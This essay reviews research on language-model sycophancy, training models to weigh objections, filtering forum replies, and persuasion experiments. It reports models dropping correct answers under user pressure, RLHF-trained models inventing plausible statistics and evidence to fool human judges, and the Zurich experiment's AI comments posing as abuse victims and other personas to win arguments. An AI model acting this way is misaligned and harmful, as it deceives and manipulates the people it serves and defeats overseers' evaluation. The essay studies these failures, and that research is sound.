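| Answer only, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 73% |

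Kim and Khashabi conclude that the side-by-side comparison corrects errors best, and in their data it did. But their models were initially right only about half the time, so every kind of objection raised accuracy. If a model started at 80% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates, every kind would lower its accuracy, and the kind that models mostly ignored would do the least harm. The real losses would probably be smaller, because these were questions on which models disagreed, and a model should be less likely to change its answer on easy ones.

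The bare assertion was the most persuasive objection, even though it gave no argument. Reasoning still had some effect, since models were more likely to accept a full rebuttal when another model rated the rebuttal's reasoning above their own. Kim and Khashabi also noticed that the models seldom apologised when they gave way, and instead altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Someone mining chat logs for concessions could easily mistake this for the model reconsidering the question.

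Longer pressure can reduce a model's accuracy more. Tan, Chin and colleagues found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly on a difficult exam-style benchmark after sustained misleading persuasion.

Studies from 2026 show large differences in how often models change their answers when challenged. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini hardly ever changed its answer when a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", while Llama 3.1 changed its answers most often. But this test counts every change as sycophancy, so it lowers a model's score for correcting its own mistake and gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies have the same problem, because they report a single rate of changed answers.

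*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. But its rebuttals cite invented papers in both cases, so a model that switches to the right answer may have done so because of a fake source. Conversations like these can be used to measure how easily a model changes its answer, but they would be poor training data.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also go too far and make a model disagree with users because they have taken a side, which doesn't make it any better at judging arguments. *SWAY* (2026) tested a prompt that has the model consider how it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. On a scale where positive scores mean leaning towards the user's view, the prompt cut Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07 in one condition. Claude Haiku already leaned slightly away from the user, and the prompt pushed it further,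 to as low as −0.37.

### Training on both kinds of challenge

Laban and colleagues warn against training a model never to change its answer, even though such a model would show no FlipFlop effect. They generated 10,000 conversations in which the model's first answer was challenged. In half of them the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in the other half it kept a right answer.

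Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations about a single task made the problem worse. The best version was trained on three tasks, forty different challenges and some ordinary instruction data, which cut the loss of accuracy from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the loss fell from 26.5 points but was still about 13. Apologies dropped much further, from 61% of conversations to 1.4%, so it seems much easier to change how a model sounds when challenged than to improve its decisions.

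Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested one-sided training. Models trained only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, did poorly when they needed to do the other. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, uses dialogues between models that include both good and bad persuasion, and it gave the best overall results. Dialogues between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also improved a model with 70 billion, so the examples don't have to come from a stronger model.

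### Why copying corrections isn't enough

Fine-tuning a model on human concessions trains it to imitate people correcting themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong with this kind of training, using a model's own corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve maths problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. The prompt was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

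They then trained the model in several ways. The last two columns show the share of all problems where the second try corrected a wrong answer or made a right answer wrong.

| Training | First try right | Second try right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
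| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The second row is the closest to training on concessions from a forum, because every example ends with someone fixing a mistake. The model learned to change its answers but not when to change them. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. In another version of the imitation training, the same addition produced a model that didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

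The examples also contained the original model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at fixing those mistakes but worse at fixing the new ones it made. Forum users' mistakes probably differ from the trained model's even more than the original model's do.

SCoRe avoids this by training the model on its own attempts throughout. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse. Without the bonus and penalty, the second answer added 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

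Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced corrections much earlier, in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems and inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. On some of the hardest problems, accuracy was about 94% for a model trained on solutions where each step had a 50% chance of starting with an error, compared with about 78% for a model trained on the same amount of error-free text. Training on these errors didn't lead the models to make many of their own.

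The researchers couldn't get the same result with light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of a model. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took about as much computing as pre-training. Human concessions might therefore help more in pre-training than in a small dataset at the end of training. But the inserted errors were all of one kind, trying to calculate a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on, and every correction was right. Forum threads contain many kinds of errors, and some of the corrections are wrong.

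### A model that argues against itself

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, November 2026) is the most direct attempt to teach a model both to hold firm when right and to concede when wrong. The model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without seeing the correct answer. It then returns to its original role, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is right, and gives a final answer. The model argues against its right answers as well as its wrong ones. If it faced objections only when it was wrong, it could learn to concede every time.

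The model earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer (or 2 if both its first answer and the objection were wrong) and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for ending up wrong after a right objection. A program checks everything against the known answer, so the method needs no human labels.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with 327 questions and 17 challengers, 15 of which were outside models, from small ones to frontier systems. The first two columns below cover cases where exactly one side was right. The last column again applies the rates to a model that starts at 80%, with every objection flipping the answer.

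| Model | Held when right | Yielded when wrong | Final accuracy, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 82% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 39% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 83% |

Before training, Gemma gave in to almost any objection. After training, both models were much better at holding firm against wrong objections, but they rejected nearly half of the correct ones. For a model whose initial answers are right 80% of the time, this is only slightly better than ignoring every objection. The training would help more if the model were initially right half the time, since its accuracy would then rise to 71% or 72%.

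The trained model therefore improved partly by yielding less often and partly by getting better at choosing which objections to accept. The researchers gave the trained and untrained versions of Gemma the same first answers and the same objections, and biased the untrained version towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The untrained version still scored 7.5 points lower with objections from one outside model and 4.4 points lower with objections from another.

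Training only for accuracy and training with SCoRe both improved the models' first answers, but neither made the models better at deciding what to do when challenged. The content of the objections also mattered. Training Qwen with objections unrelated to its answer produced an average gain of 2.7 points on nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method.

The main limitation, as with Critique-RL, is that the reward depends on knowing the right answer.

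### People and models watching the same debates

If people were much better than models at deciding when to change their minds, their concessions would be valuable examples for models to learn from. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again.

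Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, which was sometimes the false one, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Hearing both sides seems to have helped, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. In a variant where the final question covered a related point, participants scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

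Models that judged the debates without an assigned belief had mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little too strong, since one of the weaker models did improve. The models started with far more right answers than the people, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. The study is encouraging for human oversight, but it doesn't show that people are better than models at knowing when to concede.

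Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven model judges, gave each judge a true or false belief about a debate's topic, and let them discuss the debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. A dataset of concessions from discussions between identical models could therefore teach a model to follow the majority.

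### What human concessions could add

Human concessions cover many subjects where a program can't check the answer. Unlike a chatbot's "You're right, I apologise for the confusion", they can also include reasons, such as the explanations people give when they award deltas on r/ChangeMyView.

The four outcomes leave out partial concession. If someone objects to three claims in an answer and is right about one, a good reply accepts that point and defends the other two. In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) studied a similar move, where a challenger grants a point before disagreeing. In one of their examples, a commenter agrees that a film's quality matters, then argues that if both versions are good, neither has to be better.

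Musi and colleagues expected "yes, but" concessions to be persuasive, but found them almost equally often in comments that won deltas and comments that didn't. They looked only at sentences containing "but", "though", "however" or "while". Freeborn and colleagues counted a much broader category and found a link between conceding points and winning deltas.

It may not matter much for training which result is right, since the aim is to teach a model to tell the points it should accept from those it shouldn't. The examples would still need checking, because a commenter may politely concede a point that is false. They would also be easier to find now, because a current language model could probably do much better than Musi and colleagues' detector, which scored only 46 out of 100 on their test set.

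### People who leave without saying so

Many people who lose an argument online stop replying. ChangeMyView's rules tell users to award a delta if they have even hinted that their view has changed, but most of the active threads in the *Winning Arguments* data ended without one. Some of those posters had good reason to keep their view, while others may have changed their minds later or realised they were wrong and not wanted to say so, and the thread looks the same in each case.

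Suppose a forum has 100 threads where the poster was wrong and got a correct rebuttal, and 100 where the poster was right and got a false one.

| What the poster did | Poster wrong, rebuttal right | Poster right, rebuttal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | 20 | 5 |
| Argued back | 30 | 35 |
| Left without replying | 50 | 60 |

Collecting only the concessions would give 25 examples, and the poster was right to concede in 20 of them, a precision of 80%. But every example shows a person giving way, so a model trained on them could learn to concede every time. When Gemini imitated only successful corrections, it didn't go as far as conceding every time, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before.

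Adding the 65 posters who argued back would supply examples of holding firm, but 30 of them were wrong, so nearly half of those examples would teach the model to be stubborn. Treating silence as holding firm would add another 110 examples, 50 of them from posters who were wrong. Most of the people who would have made the best examples of conceding are either missing from the data or mislabeled.

Other kinds of text have similar gaps. Ye and colleagues point out that people who notice a mistake while writing an article usually delete it, so readers never see the mistake and its correction. Laban and colleagues suggest that challenges are rare in models' training data and mostly appear where the models were wrong, which would teach them to give way whenever someone objects. Their balanced conversations reduced the problem, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

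No published study appears to have used concessions from real discussions to train a model to concede. Musi and colleagues trained only a concession detector. The studies that mined corrections from chat logs trained models to write better answers, not to decide whether a correction was right.

Forums may work better as a source of objections instead. Researchers could choose posts with checkable claims, collect right and wrong replies to each, and reward the model for accepting the right replies and rejecting the wrong ones, much as Abbasloo and Cheng do with objections the model writes itself. The objections would then sound like those of real people, and it wouldn't matter how many posters had left without replying. In the rice thread, the model would have to accept the reply about the toxin and reject "Nobody should ever reheat rice", regardless of which had persuaded the original poster.

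## Trolling, fallacies and votes: how bad arguments pass the filters

Anyone who collects right and wrong replies from a forum has to tell them apart, and replies go wrong in several ways. Some people are trolling, which means posting to provoke or disrupt, not to argue in earnest. Others mean what they say but argue badly. The hardest replies to deal with are examples of sophistry, argument that persuades by means that don't depend on its being right. Here are three invented replies to the rice post:

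| Reply | Fault | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| "Enjoy your night in hospital, moron." | Trolling | The insult |
| "My grandmother left rice out all her life and lived to 94." | Bad argument made in earnest | The reasoning, since one person proves little |
| "The toxin only forms above 60°C, so rice on a counter can't contain any." | Sophistry | Nothing, unless the reader checks the temperature, which is made up |

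A filter for profanity, like Shepherd's, or for toxicity checks wording, so it would catch only the first and let the other two through. Such filters also miss trolls who avoid rude words. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) found that negative words made up 3.7% of the text in CNN.com comments that users had flagged for abuse and 3.4% in the rest, so counting negative words would barely separate the two groups.

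### Ordinary people who troll

If a few habitual trolls wrote most of the bad comments, a miner could remove everything they had posted. Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary people troll too. They paid 667 people to take a quiz and then join an online discussion. People given easy word and maths puzzles averaged 11.2 right answers out of 15, while those given puzzles that were nearly impossible in the time allowed averaged 1.9. The researchers told everyone how they compared with a supposed average of 8, which put the group with the hard puzzles in a worse mood.

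Participants then read an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primaries and had to post at least one comment. The first three comments beneath the article were either civil or trolling. Two experts who didn't know each participant's conditions judged whether each new post was trolling.

| Share of new posts that were trolling | Civil comments first | Troll comments first |
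|---|---|---|
| After the easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| After the hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Even the lowest figure is high, partly because the experts counted as trolling anything offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger, whatever the writer intended. Some of those writers were probably arguing in earnest. Participants also had to comment, whereas a real reader with nothing to say can leave. The differences between the conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

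The CNN.com data shows a similar pattern. Users flagged 3.5% of the site's 16.5 million posts, and 26% of the flagged posts came from people with no flags in earlier discussions. A newcomer who wrote the fifth post in an exchange had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four posts were flagged, 7% if one was, and 49% if all four were. The effect also appeared when the researchers compared exchanges under the same article, so differences between articles can't fully explain it.

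Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which posts would get flags. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model that used the preceding posts in the discussion scored 0.74, and one that used the person's history scored 0.66. Blocking known trolls would therefore leave a lot of trolling in the data. Dropping every exchange that starts badly would catch more trolling, but would also lose the replies of people who stayed calm, since about half of the newcomers' posts had no flag even after four flagged posts.

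The flags may not identify trolling reliably. The researchers had experts label 500 posts and report that the flags had a precision of 66%, which would mean that about a third of flagged posts weren't trolling. But they also say the result shows that almost all flagged posts were trolling, so they may have swapped the 66% with the 94% they report for the share of troll posts that were flagged.

### Personal attacks on ChangeMyView

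An ad hominem argument attacks the person instead of what they said. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied these attacks on ChangeMyView, whose moderators delete rude or hostile comments. The researchers recovered the deleted comments with Reddit's help and used the moderators' decisions as labels. Among about 2 million posts, they found 3,866 attacks, or 0.2%. They cite a study that rated 19.5% of comments under news articles uncivil, so ChangeMyView seems unusually polite, even allowing for the different definitions.

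To check the moderators' labels, the researchers showed crowd workers 452 comments, about half of them labelled as attacks. The workers agreed with the labels 87.8% of the time. The workers also found 11 attacks that the moderators had missed, about 5% of the comments without the label. The researchers had picked those comments to resemble the attacks, so the rate for the whole forum is probably lower. But even if only 1% of the forum's other comments were missed attacks, there would be about 20,000 of them, five times as many as the moderators caught.

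Workers then highlighted the words that made each of 400 comments an attack. Of the highlighted passages, 31.3% were vulgar insults and 13% mocked the other person's literacy, as in "Reading comprehension is your friend". Others were condescending or sarcastic. A profanity filter would miss most of the mockery, condescension and sarcasm.

A trained classifier does better, but because attacks are rare, it would also remove many comments that aren't attacks. Habernal and colleagues' best classifier was right 81% of the time on an even mix of attacks and other comments. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, running it on the whole forum would remove about 3,100 attacks and 380,000 other comments. A current language model would make far fewer mistakes, but anyone using one should still check how many good replies it removes.

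The researchers also took exchanges between two people and compared the three comments before an attack with the three before a delta. A neural network predicted which was coming with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then read the comments to see which words had most influenced its predictions. The warning signs included swearing, but most contained no profanity. Others were sarcasm, giving orders ("google this"), and accusing the other person of not reading, of committing a fallacy or of having no evidence.

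Good critics also show some of those signs, such as asking for statistics, which is a reasonable reply to an unsupported claim. A filter that removed comments likely to start a fight would therefore remove some of the best critiques along with the rude ones. The network also wrongly treated polite disagreement and topic words such as "racism" and "abortion" as warning signs, so it would perform worst on the subjects people argue about most.

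In 48.6% of threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment. Habernal and colleagues link this to the popular belief that people resort to insults when they run out of arguments. Running out of arguments can't be the usual explanation, because about 66% of attackers hadn't posted in the thread before.

### Replies that name a fallacy

Bad arguments made in earnest are harder to find, but other users sometimes point them out. If someone defends leaving cooked rice out because people have always done it, another user might reply, "That's an appeal to tradition." This looks like an ideal critique because it disagrees with the argument and names the flaw.

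In *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021) built a dataset from replies that accuse other comments of fallacies. They searched a year of Reddit comments for the names of fallacies and found about 105,000 matches. They listed the 32 most common types, set aside those that Habernal and colleagues had already covered, and read 20 accusations of each remaining type. They dropped a type if users often misunderstood it, or if more than 60% of the accused comments contained no fallacy.

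Eight types of fallacy remained, including appeal to nature, slippery slope and hasty generalisation. Two crowd workers read each comment alleged to contain a fallacy, and an expert decided when they disagreed. Of the 3,358 comments, 1,708 (51%) contained the alleged fallacy.

The accusations were therefore right only about half the time, even after the researchers dropped the least reliable types. The true figure may be lower, because the workers could see the accusation and may have been inclined to agree with it. The wording of an accusation also only weakly predicted whether it was right. A BERT classifier that read only the accusation scored 67 out of 100, where guessing would score about 50.

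Judging fallacies is also difficult for people who take their time. The workers' agreement ranged from 0.38 for hasty generalisation to 0.64 for appeal to authority, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers don't agree on the categories either. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) started with 41 fallacies from earlier work and merged them into 20 after a trial. It also accepts that annotators may give the same text different but plausible labels.

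Sahai and colleagues also trained models to identify the fallacies without seeing the accusation. On their larger dataset, the best model scored 69 on appeals to nature. Its score fell to 22 when they hid the 30 words most typical of that fallacy, such as "animals" and "meat", because it had mostly learned to recognise arguments about eating meat. Scores for most other fallacies fell much less, and newer models probably rely less on such shortcuts.

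Even a correct accusation of fallacy shows only that the reasoning is weak. Someone who says that rice belongs in the fridge "because my doctor said so" appeals to authority under the researchers' definition, but the advice is correct. A critic trained on these replies might reject correct answers because people defended them badly. It could still be useful if it learned to flag inadequate reasons without marking the answers wrong.

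### What one early vote does

Votes could in principle help identify bad arguments that can't be detected from their wording, since some readers will know that the 60°C in the third reply is made up. But voters can usually see how others have voted, and this affects their own votes.

Muchnik, Taylor and Aral (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured the effect on a news-sharing site over five months. They couldn't name the site, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* notes that they illustrated its features with screenshots of Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a single upvote, a single downvote or no added vote. Random assignment was essential because a good comment tends to attract upvotes both early and late, even if the early ones don't cause the later ones.

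An extra upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised final scores by 25% on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two effects cancelled out. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) also reports little sign that the extra vote drew in a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

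MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT. Votes on a programming forum may therefore be more trustworthy than votes on a political one, though the finding comes from only one site.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and found nearly the opposite for comments. One early upvote had no clear effect on a comment's average final score, while one early downvote lowered it by 37.4%. These figures are rough because a few comments with enormous scores distort the averages. Some of the study's other tests also found that upvoted comments ended with higher scores.

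The difference may be due to how the sites order comments. Glenski and Weninger say that the earlier site sorted comments by time, so people could still see a downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit ranks comments by score, so a downvoted comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct its score.

Random early votes can therefore change which comments pass a vote-based filter. Shepherd's rules for mostly right answers used a threshold of 10. If the average effects applied to every comment, one that would have scored 8 would reach 10 after an early upvote on the first site and pass. One that would have scored 15 would end up just above 9 after an early downvote on Reddit and fail. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem because the effects are proportional. With a threshold of 100, the same early upvote would let through a comment that would otherwise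 have scored 80.

In the experiments, early votes were random, so they favoured good and bad comments equally. Real early votes come from whoever arrives first, and if those people share a mistaken belief, later voters may amplify it.

### Controlling for a comment's age

Older comments also score higher because more people have seen them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit, tries to correct for this. Stevens (2023), in *Predicting Helpful Responses*, puts its size at 385,000 items across 18 subject areas, including cooking and legal advice. Each item has a post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and two comments that answer it, with the later comment having the higher score.

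According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, an earlier comment's higher score might only reflect extra time in view, but a later comment that overtakes an earlier one has probably done so because readers preferred it. The rule needs no estimate of how many people saw each comment, but it excludes every pair in which the earlier comment was also the favourite.

It doesn't remove the effect of early votes. Suppose the first comment would score 20 and the second 17. An early upvote that raised the second comment's score by 25% would take it to just over 21, and the dataset would record it as the preferred answer. Requiring a wide gap between the scores would remove close cases like this.

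The preference label is meant to show which comment readers found more helpful, not which was more accurate, and readers may prefer a funny or reassuring answer to a right one. The data is also of limited use for teaching a model to write critiques, because both comments reply to the post and neither has to mention the other. It is better suited to training a model that scores answers.

### What models learn from approval

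Training a model against such scores can make matters worse, because the model learns what voters reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model using scores learned from Stack Exchange upvotes, and its answers became longer and worse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a model towards answers people approve of. Wen and colleagues tested whether it makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the model had to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different rewards, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from users' choices between two models' answers on the site Chatbot Arena. In the second task, programming, they imitated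 human approval by rewarding programs that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

Human evaluators then judged the models' work without knowing whether the models had produced it before or after training. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program.

| | Questions, task reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
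|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' errors, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, the judges did worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

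The trained models learned to argue better for wrong answers. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained one stayed consistent. It also chose misleading passages, made subtler errors about cause and effect, and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

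When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and are now old, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. But a stronger model should be better at finding convincing arguments for wrong answers. If a developer rewards a critic with votes or deltas, the critic may learn to write more replies like the one about 60°C.

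### What an opponent adds

One possible remedy is to have another model argue the opposite case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this on questions from the same reading test. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each defended one of two answers, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the debates. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

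The researchers rewarded one set of models for winning debates and another for persuading the judge with no opponent, whichever answer they had to defend. Both sets became more convincing. Training to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training to persuade unopposed didn't improve it. The debate training used only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers.

To find out why an opponent helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting arguments. These are the judge's average scores:

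| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A model for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| The same two sets of arguments, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Much of the benefit came from giving the judge a case for each answer. Reading the cases together helped a little more, since the judge could compare the evidence directly. The chance to reply seems to have mattered least. Verdicts were just as accurate in one-round debates, where neither side could respond to the other. The debaters may have been poor at refuting each other, or the judge may have ignored their refutations.

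Training against an opponent also changed what the models learned. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more text from the story. The model trained without an opponent seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotes in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Repetition works equally well for true and false claims, so rewarding it can't make a judge more accurate. Repetition is less likely to succeed when an opponent is offering evidence. The debaters' methods also worked more reliably than the lone persuaders' on a different judge, GPT-4o.

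Four points is a modest gain, and the task suited debate because the relevant evidence was always somewhere in the story. Arnesen and colleagues also note that earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Still, the comparison suggests a simple way to improve mined data: keep the replies on both sides of an argument. A judge given both the 60°C reply and the original warning about the toxin would at least have evidence that the two conflict. But people on forums don't put equal effort into both sides. If ten people defend a popular mistake and one corrects it, the judge may get much more evidence for the mistake than against it.

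### Whether to keep the bad replies

Deleting bad replies is the obvious approach, and it is supported by Cen and colleagues' caption experiment, in which training on false critiques badly damaged the model. A critic that learns by imitation shouldn't be shown insults or invented temperatures as good examples.

But a model that has to judge objections needs bad ones to practise on. Sahai and colleagues' dataset includes 1,650 comments that users wrongly accused of containing a fallacy, and each accusation is a realistic false critique that is already labelled. Mistakes in the pre-training text also helped Ye and colleagues' arithmetic models. This is compatible with Cen and colleagues' result if the effect of an error depends on whether the training data identifies it. Cen and colleagues presented bad critiques as good ones, while Ye and colleagues marked every mistake and followed it with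 the right step.

Bad replies are therefore worth keeping when someone can label them accurately. For personal attacks, moderators have already done much of the labelling. For fallacies, someone has to check the accusations, and about half will be wrong. Labelling sophistry requires checking facts, and it is hard to know which replies to check. Filters have usually removed the rude and unpopular ones, so it would make sense to spend a limited fact-checking budget on polite, popular replies that make specific claims. A critic is most likely to learn errors from those.

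## The Zurich experiment: machine-written comments in ChangeMyView

Language models are good at writing polite, popular replies that make specific claims. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written replies on ChangeMyView to see how often they would win deltas. One of the models was fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, so the experiment is a rare direct test of training on mined rebuttals. However, the team measured only persuasion, and the people it tried to persuade hadn't agreed to take part.

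### How the system wrote a comment

The team never published a full paper, but its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method. If someone had posted the rice claim on ChangeMyView that winter, the system would have handled it like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, checks that nobody needs knowledge from after December 2023 to answer the post. The rice post passes.
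2. A program assigns the post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how hard the posts are to read.
3. In the "Personalization" condition only, a model reads the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guesses their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The system drafts 16 replies.
5. An LLM judge picks a winner through a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons.
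6. An account posts the winning reply after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

The abstract adds that a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. The table shows how often the comments won a delta.

| Condition | How the system wrote the replies | Won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with the guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
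| Generic | The same three models, with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | GPT-4o fine-tuned on past delta-winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | People replying directly to a post | 3% | 2–3% |

Giving the model the poster's personal details made no detectable difference. All three conditions beat the human baseline, even though the baseline counts any delta awarded in the discussion beneath a human reply as a success for that reply. Early replies tend to do better on ChangeMyView, and the machine-written comments arrived quickly, but the team reports that its results held after it controlled for timing.

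### From 1,061 posts to 478

The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the team discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478 (45%). The deletions came after the comments, so they could depend on how the discussion went. For example, moderators may remove a post because its author never joined the discussion. Such posts would rarely produce a delta, so dropping them raises the success rate. The comparison with humans is fair only if the human baseline drops them too, which is unclear from the abstract.

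The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8%. The rates in the abstract imply an average of about 15%, assuming the three groups were roughly equal in size. The lower figure may be too low, since the total may include comments that Reddit hid from other users, but even that figure is nearly three times the human baseline. The models were probably more persuasive than the average commenter, but the abstract's "three and six times" is less certain than its intervals suggest.

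### What the 9% shows

The fine-tuned model won deltas about half as often as the untuned models did. Assuming the groups were roughly equal in size, a gap this wide would appear about 4% of the time if the fine-tuned and generic systems were equally persuasive. The difference is therefore probably real, but it's harder to tell what caused it.

The Generic and Community Aligned conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The Generic condition drew its 16 drafts from a mix of three models, while all 16 Community Aligned drafts came from one. A judge choosing among more varied drafts has a better chance of finding a strong one. Claude or Llama may also have been better than GPT-4o at this task, in which case GPT-4o might have scored 9% without fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require a fourth condition with 16 drafts from untuned GPT-4o.

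Fine-tuning could also have made the model worse at arguing. Tan and colleagues found that winning and losing comments on ChangeMyView are hard to tell apart. A model trained only on winning comments may therefore learn mostly to write like a typical ChangeMyView commenter, who wins a delta about 3% of the time. The team's stated aim for this condition was to match the forum's style and unwritten rules.

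The result counts against the simplest plan for using deltas, which is to train a strong model to imitate the winning comments. Any benefit from the fine-tuning was too small to make up for the other differences between the conditions. Mined rebuttals may still be useful, because a developer could also train on the losing comments, or keep only winning comments that turn out to be true.

We also can't tell from the 9% whether fine-tuning made the model a better or worse critic, because the team recorded deltas and not accuracy. Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, but the fine-tuned model here may have made fewer false claims and earned fewer deltas as a result. Testing this would require tuned and untuned versions of one model, the same number of drafts from each, and posts with claims that experts could check, but it wouldn't require posting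 on a live forum.

### Deltas won by false testimony

Many of the comments included invented personal histories. In *META*, ChangeMyView's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder reports another that posed as a surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

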